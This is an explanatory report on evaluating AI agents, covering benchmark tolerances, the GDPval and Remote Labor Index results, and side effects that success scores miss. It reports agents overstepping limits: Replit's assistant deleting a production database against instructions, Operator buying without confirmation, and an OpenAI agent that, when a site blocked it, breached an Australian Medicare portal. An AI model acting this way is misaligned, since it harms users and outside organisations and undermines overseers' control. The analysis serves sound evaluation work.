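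Two other studies found that wider tolerances raised scores only slightly. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 670 problems in atmospheric science to solve by writing programs. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% added only 1.9 to 3.4 points. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents carry out experiments with a robot arm in a simulated laboratory. On the 30 tasks that asked for a specific quantity or setting, widening the tolerance tenfold raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 20.7%. Most runs failed for other reasons, such as dropped parts.

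GPT-4o's 16-point gain on WirelessBench looks like an exception. GPT-4o worked without code, which probably led to more near misses, but its exact-match score also used a much stricter limit of 0.1%. Many of its near misses may have been within the 5% that the atmospheric science benchmark already allows. Tong and colleagues have not yet tested other limits.

### Who sets the tolerance

The people who build a benchmark usually set the tolerance, and their basis for it varies. Tong and colleagues describe their limits as engineering heuristics. In *EmbodiedLab*, each tolerance is the tightest that the simulated instruments support.

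Nusrat found no official tolerance for grading hand calculations in medical physics, and derived one from rounding. A program changed the inputs of each problem by up to 0.05% and recorded how much the answer changed. With an allowance for rounding in the final answer, the resulting tolerance was 1% for most kinds of calculation. This tolerance separates correct calculations from wrong ones, but it does not measure how much error a patient or a machine can tolerate. Similarly, the CAD tolerances test whether a part matches its specification, but the fit between two real parts can depend on hundredths of a millimetre.

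A tolerance borrowed from another setting can be far too wide. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026), a benchmark of engineering thermodynamics, took a 2% limit from homework grading and at first also accepted any answer within 0.5 of the reference. For an engine with an efficiency of 0.40, an answer of 0.85 would have passed. Düzkar noticed the problem and tightened the 0.5 limit to 0.02 for quantities without a unit. As the paper describes the rule, though, the 0.5 limit still applies to specific volume, the volume of one kilogram of a substance. For liquid water this is about 0.001 cubic metres, so an answer of 0.4 would pass though it is about 400 times too large.

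Even a tolerance that seems reasonable can hide a mistake the agent makes almost every time. When a radiotherapy machine is calibrated at one distance and treats at another, the calculation needs a correction for the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of 20 such problems in Nusrat's test, which made the calculated treatment 3.0% to 6.5% too strong. Nusrat's 1% tolerance caught this. On the WirelessBench scale, the same answers would have earned 0.7 or 0.9 each, making a consistent error look like slight imprecision.

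Smaller mistakes pass even the 1% and 0.5% limits. In the most complete calibration task, an agent could leave out either of two required corrections for the measuring equipment and still pass every time. Checking the individual steps would help. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) regraded medical calculations that had previously counted as correct if the final answer was within 5%. When the formula, the patient's data and the arithmetic all had to be right, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of the drop may come from a stricter rounding rule they applied at the same time.

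Any fixed limit also creates a sharp cutoff, where an error of 0.9% passes and one of 1.1% fails. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on Earth-system data, avoids this by reducing credit gradually. An answer off by twice the tolerance gets half credit, and one off by three times the tolerance gets a quarter. This suits work in which a slightly worse number does slightly more harm, but not sizing a shaft to fit into a hole, because a shaft that is a little too wide is useless.

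All these rules treat overestimates and underestimates alike, which an operator may not want. Some of Nusrat's problems ask how thick the shielding wall of a treatment room must be. A wall that is 3% too thick wastes concrete, while one that is 3% too thin exposes the people outside to more radiation. Both answers fail at a 1% tolerance and pass at 5%. A hospital that can accept only the thicker wall needs separate tolerances for high and low answers.

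## Professional tasks and paid freelance projects

A floor plan or a sales presentation has no reference answer, so a person has to judge whether it is good enough. In autumn 2025, researchers introduced two benchmarks in which people compare an agent's work with a professional's. GPT-5's work was judged at least as good as the professional's 39% of the time on OpenAI's GDPval and 1.7% of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

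Commentators drew opposite conclusions about AI and jobs from two benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Transformer covered GDPval under the headline *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, while United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* took the Remote Labor Index to mean that agents fail at 97% of real remote work. Both headlines treat a benchmark as a fair sample of professional work, but the two contain very different kinds of work.

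### Where the tasks come from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, including lawyers, nurses and concierges, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. In one task, shown on the researchers' 2026 conference poster of the same name, the agent has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a PDF manual for a golf club's concierges.

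To build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers. Clients had already paid for most of these projects. In one, the client supplied five pictures of a pair of earbuds and their case, and wanted 3D models and five short animations for marketing. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the work took 60 hours.

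| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public and supply the main results | 240 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling |
| Time a professional needs | About 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Typical deliverable | Document, spreadsheet or slides | Video, images, 3D model or web game |
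| Instructions | A request with full context, often with reference files | The client's brief, with all necessary files |
| Graders | Experts in the same occupation, comparing unlabelled versions | Trained evaluators who know which version is the professional's |
| Standard of success | As good as the professional's work, or better | The same, and acceptable to a reasonable client |

### Results from the same models

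| Agent, autumn 2025 | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | between 12% and 39% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 12% and 39% | 0.8% |
| Manus | not tested | 2.5% |

(The ranges come from TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which puts GPT-5 second and GPT-4o last, with about 12%.)

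The percentages on the Remote Labor Index represent very few projects. Manus succeeded on six of the 240 and GPT-5 on four. These projects were also relatively cheap, with Manus's six worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

The gap widened with the next models. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 had reached 71% on GDPval by February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Its gains over GPT-5 were 32 percentage points on GDPval and two projects on the Remote Labor Index. A forecast of progress on freelance projects based on progress on GDPval would have been badly wrong.

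### Why the scores were so far apart

GDPval counted GPT-5's work as a success only if it matched or beat a professional's, which it did on 39% of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the losing deliverables, and these experts called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. If 71% of the losses were usable, and all the wins and ties were too, then GPT-5 produced usable work on about 82% of the tasks (39% + 0.71 × 61%). An operator who only needs usable work could therefore find the published 39% too low.

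The score also does not show how serious the losses were. In the same ratings, about 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is nearly 2% of all its deliverables, a rate that a hospital would probably consider far too high.

Experts' preferences also depend on both accuracy and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 came first partly because of its attractive layouts, whereas GPT-5 was better at calculations and at following instructions. An operator who mainly needs correct figures might have been better off with GPT-5, despite its lower score.

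The Remote Labor Index's graders may have been harsher because they knew which work came from an AI. But many failures were obvious. Around 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Two researchers rechecked 50 comparisons and found no acceptable work that the graders had rejected. A sample that small cannot rule out wrongful rejections in up to 5.8% of cases, which is more than twice the best agent's score. Even so, its true score is very unlikely to have been above about 8%.

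Task length is a weaker explanation than it seems for why agents do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. GPT-5 and the other models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, and freelance projects take longer still. But the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the time a professional needs rises. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that take a person less time, such as transcribing music. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham discuss, has banking, consulting and law tasks that take about two hours. Its best score in February 2026 was only 30%, although its builders deliberately made the tasks hard for models.

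The kind of work probably mattered most. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They also needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favoured images, sound and video. Agents were much weaker at these than at text, and often could not tell whether their output looked right. The agents' few successes included sound effects, logos, a written report and code for interactive charts.

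This selection makes the Remote Labor Index harder than remote work as a whole in one respect, but it may be easier in another, because Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires a team or contact with the client. Neither its score nor GDPval's is therefore an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by share of GDP because they think expensive models will be worth paying for in only some fields. They are promoting their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design and leaves out government and real estate. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would not help a property company choose an agent.

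In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, many agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. Brand and Burnham suspect that this poor set-up led the tests to understate what the models could do. It was not the main cause of the low scores, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software.

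### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

| Date | Best agent on the Remote Labor Index | Score | Projects (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The best agent completed about twice as many projects as the next-best agents.

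The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. By summer, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 because it costs more to run. The Center had also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. These changes make it impossible to say how much of the increase from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models.

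Mazeika and colleagues were right that the agents of 2025 could do very few of these projects. But the 97% failure rate applied to those agents in that set-up, and it did not last. An operator who ruled out AI for design work because of that figure should have tested AI again within months.

The best GDPval score also rose, from 47.6% to 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Newer models are harder to compare with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks them on an adapted version of GDPval, but scores them relative to other models, not to people. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two.

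A high score on GDPval did not mean that an operator could already delegate whole jobs. GPT-5.2, the clearest example, scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on freelance projects. Even the more capable agents of late 2026 have trouble with work that has not been prepared for them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks from their own research institute that required the agents to gather context themselves. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

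### Questions, revisions and the cost of checking

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can find out what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index's standard prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions," and GDPval's requests contain everything the agent needs. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried versions of the GDPval requests that were 42% as long as the originals and did not explain where to find data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context, which a person could have asked for.

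As in METR's study with maintainers, the agents also get no chance to revise their work after feedback, so they may look worse than they would in use. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files before submitting them, its score rose by five percentage points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. A client's comments might help in the same way, but they take up the client's time, which neither score includes.

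Patwardhan and colleagues did estimate the cost of checking separately. Suppose an expert lets the agent try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the agent's working time, R the time for the review, H the expert's time for the task, and w the probability that the agent's work is good enough. On GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, so the expected time is

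4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. If the times stayed the same, an agent with a w below about 28% would slow the expert down. GPT-4o had a w of 12.5% and did slow the expert down. If the agent's work were always good enough but the expert still reviewed everything, the expert could be at most about 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

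The estimate is too pessimistic for an expert who can repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. It also assigns no cost to errors the reviewer misses, so it is too optimistic when one of them is serious.

Such mistakes may become harder to spot as agents improve. For one project on the Remote Labor Index, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to notice. The benchmark's evaluators have trained for this work and can compare the agent's version with the professional's, but a client who has hired an agent instead of a professional has no professional version to compare.

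AI models cannot yet replace people in checking this work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older agents matched that of human evaluators. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. Even if it approved every project that people had accepted, about two thirds of its approvals were for projects they had rejected. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may help an operator choose between agents, but not decide whether to accept a particular project.

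## Harmful actions that a success rate does not record

Human graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index examine the files an agent hands in, not what else it did while making them. This rarely matters for a slide presentation. But an agent with access to a live database, a payment card or the internet can change things nobody asked it to change, and a grader that checks only the requested result won't notice.

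### A deleted database and an unapproved purchase

In July 2025, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database, which is one that a running service depends on, although its instructions forbade this. The same year, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought something without the user's required confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite both cases and point out that internal assessments had judged the agents capable.

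The score a benchmark gives a harmful run depends on what its grader checks. Suppose a coding agent deletes the production database while adding a feature to a program. If the grader only runs tests on the code, the attempt can still pass, because software tests usually run on a temporary database. If the grader also checks the production database, the attempt fails, but it counts the same as any other failure.

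A purchase without confirmation is even easier to miss. If the user wanted the item, a grader that checks for the order passes the attempt. τ-bench likewise passes returns that the customer never confirmed. If the user only wanted to know the price, a grader that checks the agent's answer passes the attempt as long as the price is right. The attempt would fail only if someone had thought in advance to have the grader check that no order was placed.

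In both incidents, the person harmed had set a limit in advance. One lost live data that the agent had instructions not to touch, and the other paid for a purchase they had not agreed to.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The third incident happened during OpenAI's own work on its models. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model on 18 June 2026 to search the internet for information about public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked and looked for other ways to get the information.

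According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance. It read public and non-public files there and created a small test file on the server.

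The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

The aftermath was more costly. The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers. It moved the data to more secure systems and started a forensic investigation. It also wanted to bring criminal charges if possible, but by late September it had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

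A grader for a research task normally compares the agent's answer with a key or a list of criteria. It would have passed this run if the agent reported the right spending figures and failed it otherwise. The score would not have shown that the agent had entered a government server without permission. The breach could even have raised the score if the figures the agent needed were in files it had no right to read.

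The evidence was in OpenAI's records, but nobody had looked for it. The company's security team reviewed past runs and documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months later. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a model's training if the model uses the internet in unintended ways.

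So little harm resulted partly because of luck. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that wasn't very high, and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. A parliamentary inquiry later asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company did not know, because it would depend on each provider's security.

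An evaluator who recorded only the damage would therefore rate the run as almost harmless, although the same behaviour could be disastrous on another server. This is a good reason to count unauthorised actions separately from their consequences. Rabanser and colleagues' compliance score, for example, counts a rule violation even if it causes no visible harm.

### How a customer can pay twice for a completed task

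An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule, simply because a network connection fails at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent has to collect an $80 payment and record the invoice as paid:

| The agent's action | Effect | Reply to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a charge of $80 | The card is charged $80 | None, because the connection fails |
| Repeats the request | The card is charged another $80 | Payment successful |
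| Records the invoice as paid | The invoice shows $80, paid | Record saved |

The attempt passes because the grader finds the right invoice, with the right amount, marked as paid, even though the customer was charged twice and has paid $160. The agent may have no record of the first charge, so it can honestly report that everything went well.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, study this kind of error. They call a tool call "atomic" if its reply accurately reflects what the call changed. Real tools often fall short of this in one of four ways:

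- The reply never arrives, although the tool has received the request and may have carried it out.
- The action succeeds, but the change takes a while to become visible, so an agent that checks too early finds the old data.
- The tool carries out only part of the action, sometimes without reporting an error.
- Another person or program has changed the data since the agent last read it, so the action fails.

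Repeating a call is right if the action failed, but it can create a duplicate if the action succeeded. As a remedy, the researchers tested software between the agent and the tool that checks whether the intended change has already happened and repeats the call only if it has not. The software also attaches an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore repeats.

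Mansoor and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent records an invoice. In the other, it creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. The agent attempted each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, both with and without the remedy, for a total of 300 runs. They counted the runs with duplicated actions separately from the successes.

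| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Duplicates, retry only | Success, check first | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, low | 100% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 52% | 96% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 76% | 100% | 20% |
| New customer, low | 92% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| New customer, medium | 84% | 44% | 100% | 16% |
| New customer, high | 64% | 72% | 100% | 20% |

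On the invoice task, the agent that simply retried passed 24 of its 25 runs at the highest fault level but duplicated an action in 19 of the 25. At least 18 of the passing runs therefore contained a duplicate. Between the lowest and highest fault levels, the number of runs with duplicates rose from 8 to 19 while the number of successes fell by one, so an operator who monitored only the success rate would have had almost no warning.

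The instructions for the new-customer task allow only one message. The success condition given in the paper covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so a second welcome message would not have caused a failure. At the highest fault level, the agent with the remedy passed all 25 runs even though five of them contained duplicates.

The experiment can't show how common duplicates are in real use, because the researchers chose the fault rates and told the retry-only agent to repeat failed calls without checking and not to use idempotency keys. At the highest fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent had sent the request. If a task takes three calls, the chance of at least one such timeout is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, which is close to the 72% and 76% of runs that had duplicates. The same calculation gives 49% at the medium level,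 where 44% and 52% of runs had duplicates, and 14% at the low level, where 20% and 32% did. The duplicate rates are thus roughly what the set-up would be expected to produce, and an agent free to check before retrying might produce far fewer duplicates.

The benefit of checking first is more convincing, since both versions of the agent faced the same sequence of faults. Duplicates fell in all six comparisons. The paper describes all six reductions as statistically significant, but its p-values for new customers at the low and medium levels are 0.050 and 0.062, at or just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even with checking first, a fifth of the runs at the highest level had duplicates. One likely reason is that the check can return old data, leading the agent to conclude wrongly that the action failed.

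In a separate test on the new-customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checks for the change and, if it is missing, reports a failure instead of retrying. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the version that checks and then retries. The researchers consider the two comparable. For payments, an operator may still prefer the version that never retries, since a missing payment is usually easier to fix than a double charge.

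### Why testing misses these errors

A grader can detect a side effect only in the data it inspects. The invoice task's success condition covers only one row of a table, so adding a second row does not change the score. τ-bench checks the whole database, so it would catch a double charge recorded there, but not a second email to the customer. When an agent works on the open internet, as in the Medicare case, the grader would have to check other organisations' servers for changes, which is impossible in practice.

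The test environment can also make harmful actions impossible or inconsequential. In a mock shop, the money isn't real and the evaluator can restore the database after each attempt. Often the environment has no production system to delete or real card to charge, so a good score is no evidence that the agent would avoid these actions in real use.

Simulated tools also tend to work perfectly. Mansoor and colleagues make this criticism of two established benchmarks, ToolBench and AgentBench. If no reply ever gets lost, an agent that retries blindly will never produce the duplicates that it would produce on a bad connection. (OccuBench, with its deliberate faults, is an exception, but its completion rate still doesn't count duplicates separately.)

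An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, writing about a different OpenAI incident, argues that evaluators must examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions. "A single output or benchmark score cannot capture that," the expert writes, and the same system may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. This seems right, and it means that even a careful reading of transcripts can't show whether an agent would have done something harmful that it never had the chance to do in the test.

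Giving agents real access during tests puts outsiders at risk. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the Medicare breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a separate internal evaluation. A sealed environment would have protected both organisations, but OpenAI would have learned less about how its agents behave when a real website refuses them.

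Some errors are also too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Take an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing this at least once in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file about once in every 10,000 requests. An evaluator who tests it on 300 tasks will most likely see no wrong deletions, the same result as for an agent that never makes this error. But an operator whose agent handles 10,000 requests a day should expect about one wrong deletion a day. Even if the error does appear once in the test, it lowers the success rate by only a third of a percentage point, and by nothing if the agent also delivers the requested result.

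Other industries set limits on error rates that are far too low to check with a few hundred trials. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The lower the limit an operator sets for a rare error, the more trials it needs to check that limit.

### Incidents without a denominator

A sceptic could object that these incidents are anecdotes, selected because they were alarming, while runs in which an agent does no harm go unreported. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents could have caused the same harm, and no such figure exists for Replit or Operator. Without a rate, the incidents don't show that agents are worse than employees, who also delete databases and charge customers twice, or that one company's agent is worse than another's.

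The Medicare case comes closest to having a denominator, since Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But most of those runs may have involved no internet access, or no website that refused the agent's requests, so a rate based on all of them could greatly understate how often such breaches happen when a website blocks an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that the review had found 100 breaches in two billion runs, or one in 20 million. If only 10,000 of the runs had put an agent with internet access in front of a website that blocked it, the rate in that situation would be 1%. The second rate is the relevant one for an operator who wants an agent to do research online.

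The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI. Fortune reports that OpenAI is developing a framework for disclosing such incidents, but that some safety researchers object because it is voluntary. Australia's government is expected to make reporting mandatory, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI would support this. Mandatory reporting would make the count of incidents more complete, but it would not show how many runs could have led to one.

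The incidents establish that these kinds of error occur, though the sceptic is right that they provide no rate. A single case refutes the assumption that an agent will never delete a database if its instructions forbid it. If an agent can do its work without permission to delete production data, an operator who learns of the Replit case doesn't need to know how often such deletions happen before withdrawing that permission.

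According to Information Age, the model in the Medicare case was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach does not show that a public product would do the same. Replit's and Operator's errors are more relevant to customers because they involved products in use, but both date from 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

An operator can calculate the rate of some errors from its own records. For example, a shop knows how many payments its agent has processed and can search them for customers who paid twice for the same order.

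## Deciding when to act and when to hand over to a person

An agent can avoid some harmful errors by handing doubtful decisions to a person, but its accuracy does not show whether it will.

Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 refund requests, and each would decide 900 of them correctly. The first acts on all its decisions and makes 100 errors. The second hands over the 150 decisions it is least sure of, including 80 it would have got wrong, and makes 20 errors on the other 850. A benchmark that requires a decision on every request would score both agents at 90%.

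Real models with the same accuracy differ in a similar way. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no definite answer, for example because information was missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 both got between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions right, but Gemini answered 10% of the unanswerable questions and MiMo answered 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, and answered 38% of the unanswerable ones. These models only answered questions, but an agent with the same tendency would act when it lacks the information to decide.

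### The handover rule

Let c be the loss from a handover, mainly the person's time, and w the loss from a wrong action. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. The simplest version of the rule assumes a right action causes no loss and the person always decides correctly.

A handover then costs c, whatever the agent would have decided. Acting costs w if the agent is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × w. Acting is cheaper when

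(1 − p) × w < c.

Dividing by w gives 1 − p < c/w, and therefore

p > 1 − c/w.

If a wrong action costs four times as much as a handover (w = 4c), the agent should act when it is more than 1 − 1/4 = 75% likely to be right. If a wrong action costs fifty times as much (w = 50c), the threshold is 1 − 1/50 = 98%. For a handover that costs $5, the calculation looks like this:

| Probability of being right | Expected cost of acting, w = $20 | Expected cost of acting, w = $250 | Cost of a handover |
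|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $6.00 | $75.00 | $5 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $50.00 | $5 |
| 95% | $1.00 | $12.50 | $5 |
| 99% | $0.20 | $2.50 | $5 |

If each wrong refund costs $20, the agent that always acts loses $2,000 to errors. The agent that hands over 150 requests loses $400 to errors and uses $750 of staff time, for a total cost of $1,150.

An agent that is right 95% of the time would do well on most benchmarks. But if errors cost fifty times as much as handovers, it should hand over every decision unless it can tell which ones are more than 98% likely to be right. (The rule also needs a price for each error, which an operator cannot always give.)

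In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970. Researchers now use it to test whether language models abstain when they should, often with thresholds of 75% and 90%. According to *Answer or Abstain* (2026), these thresholds correspond to treating an error as 4 and 10 times as bad as an abstention.

Sometimes the alternative to acting is to do nothing, which can also be a mistake. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, study this choice between acting and holding back. Let p now be the probability that action is needed, w the cost of acting when it isn't, and h the cost of holding back when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w and holding back one of p × h, so acting is cheaper when

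p > w / (w + h).

In one example, a university decides whether to offer a student academic support. Unnecessary support counts as a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out counts as a loss of 1,000. The university should therefore offer support whenever the chance of the student dropping out without it is above 100/1,100, or about 9%, even if the student will probably stay anyway.

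The two rules give similar thresholds when wrong actions are very harmful. If wrongly holding back is as bad as a handover (h = c), the act-or-hold threshold is 80% for w = 4c and just over 98% for w = 50c. This threshold is slightly higher than the handover threshold because holding back does no harm when acting would have been wrong, whereas a handover always takes up someone's time.

### The thresholds that models use by default

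*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how confident eight models had to be before they acted. The tests used records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. The models had to predict, for example, whether a lender had approved an application or whether readers had considered a comment toxic.

Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model received the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The basic version of the test did not mention costs.

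All eight models escalated less often when the hint indicated higher accuracy. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the handover rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a wrong action that would justify it |
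|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 handovers |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 handovers |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 handovers |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 handovers |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 handovers |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 handovers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

(A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy. The paper also gives 54% for Qwen3.5-9B in one place.)

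Neither size nor model family predicts a model's threshold for handing over. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The study covered only eight models, so it could not have detected a weak effect of size. Even so, an operator can't assume that a new version of a model will hand over as often as the old one.

These thresholds can be judged wrong only for a particular operator, because the models had no information about how bad an error would be. Suppose an operator considers an error four times as bad as a handover. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction that is 60% likely to be right, although the expected harm of acting is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times that of a handover. GPT-5-nano would usually hand over when its prediction is 85% likely to be right, although the expected harm of acting is only 0.15 ×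 4 = 0.6 times that of a handover.

A single threshold also only roughly describes when a model escalates. Several models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased. On an additional set of ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, Qwen3.5-9B predicted people's choices with 61% accuracy, above its threshold, yet it escalated 68% of the cases. An operator should therefore measure the threshold on the kind of decision its agent will handle.

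### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by repeating the test without the hint and comparing the escalation rates. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and when the hint indicated 85% accuracy, they inferred that its own estimate was 85%.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and type of case. On average, they estimated their own accuracy at 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments.

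The method assumes that the hint affects only the model's confidence. If the hint also raises the possibility of error, the model will escalate more often when given the hint and look overconfident without it. The 66% figure is therefore less certain than a comparison with the models' stated confidence.

Confidence did not predict caution either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but was one of the two models most inclined to escalate.

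Overconfidence does more harm when errors are more serious. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a handover (w = 4c), an agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. An agent that overestimates that chance by 10 percentage points will act at 65%, where the expected loss from acting equals 1.4 handovers. If a wrong action is 50 times as bad (w = 50c), the threshold is 98%, but the same agent will act at 88%, where the expected loss equals six handovers.

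### Stating costs, reasoning and training

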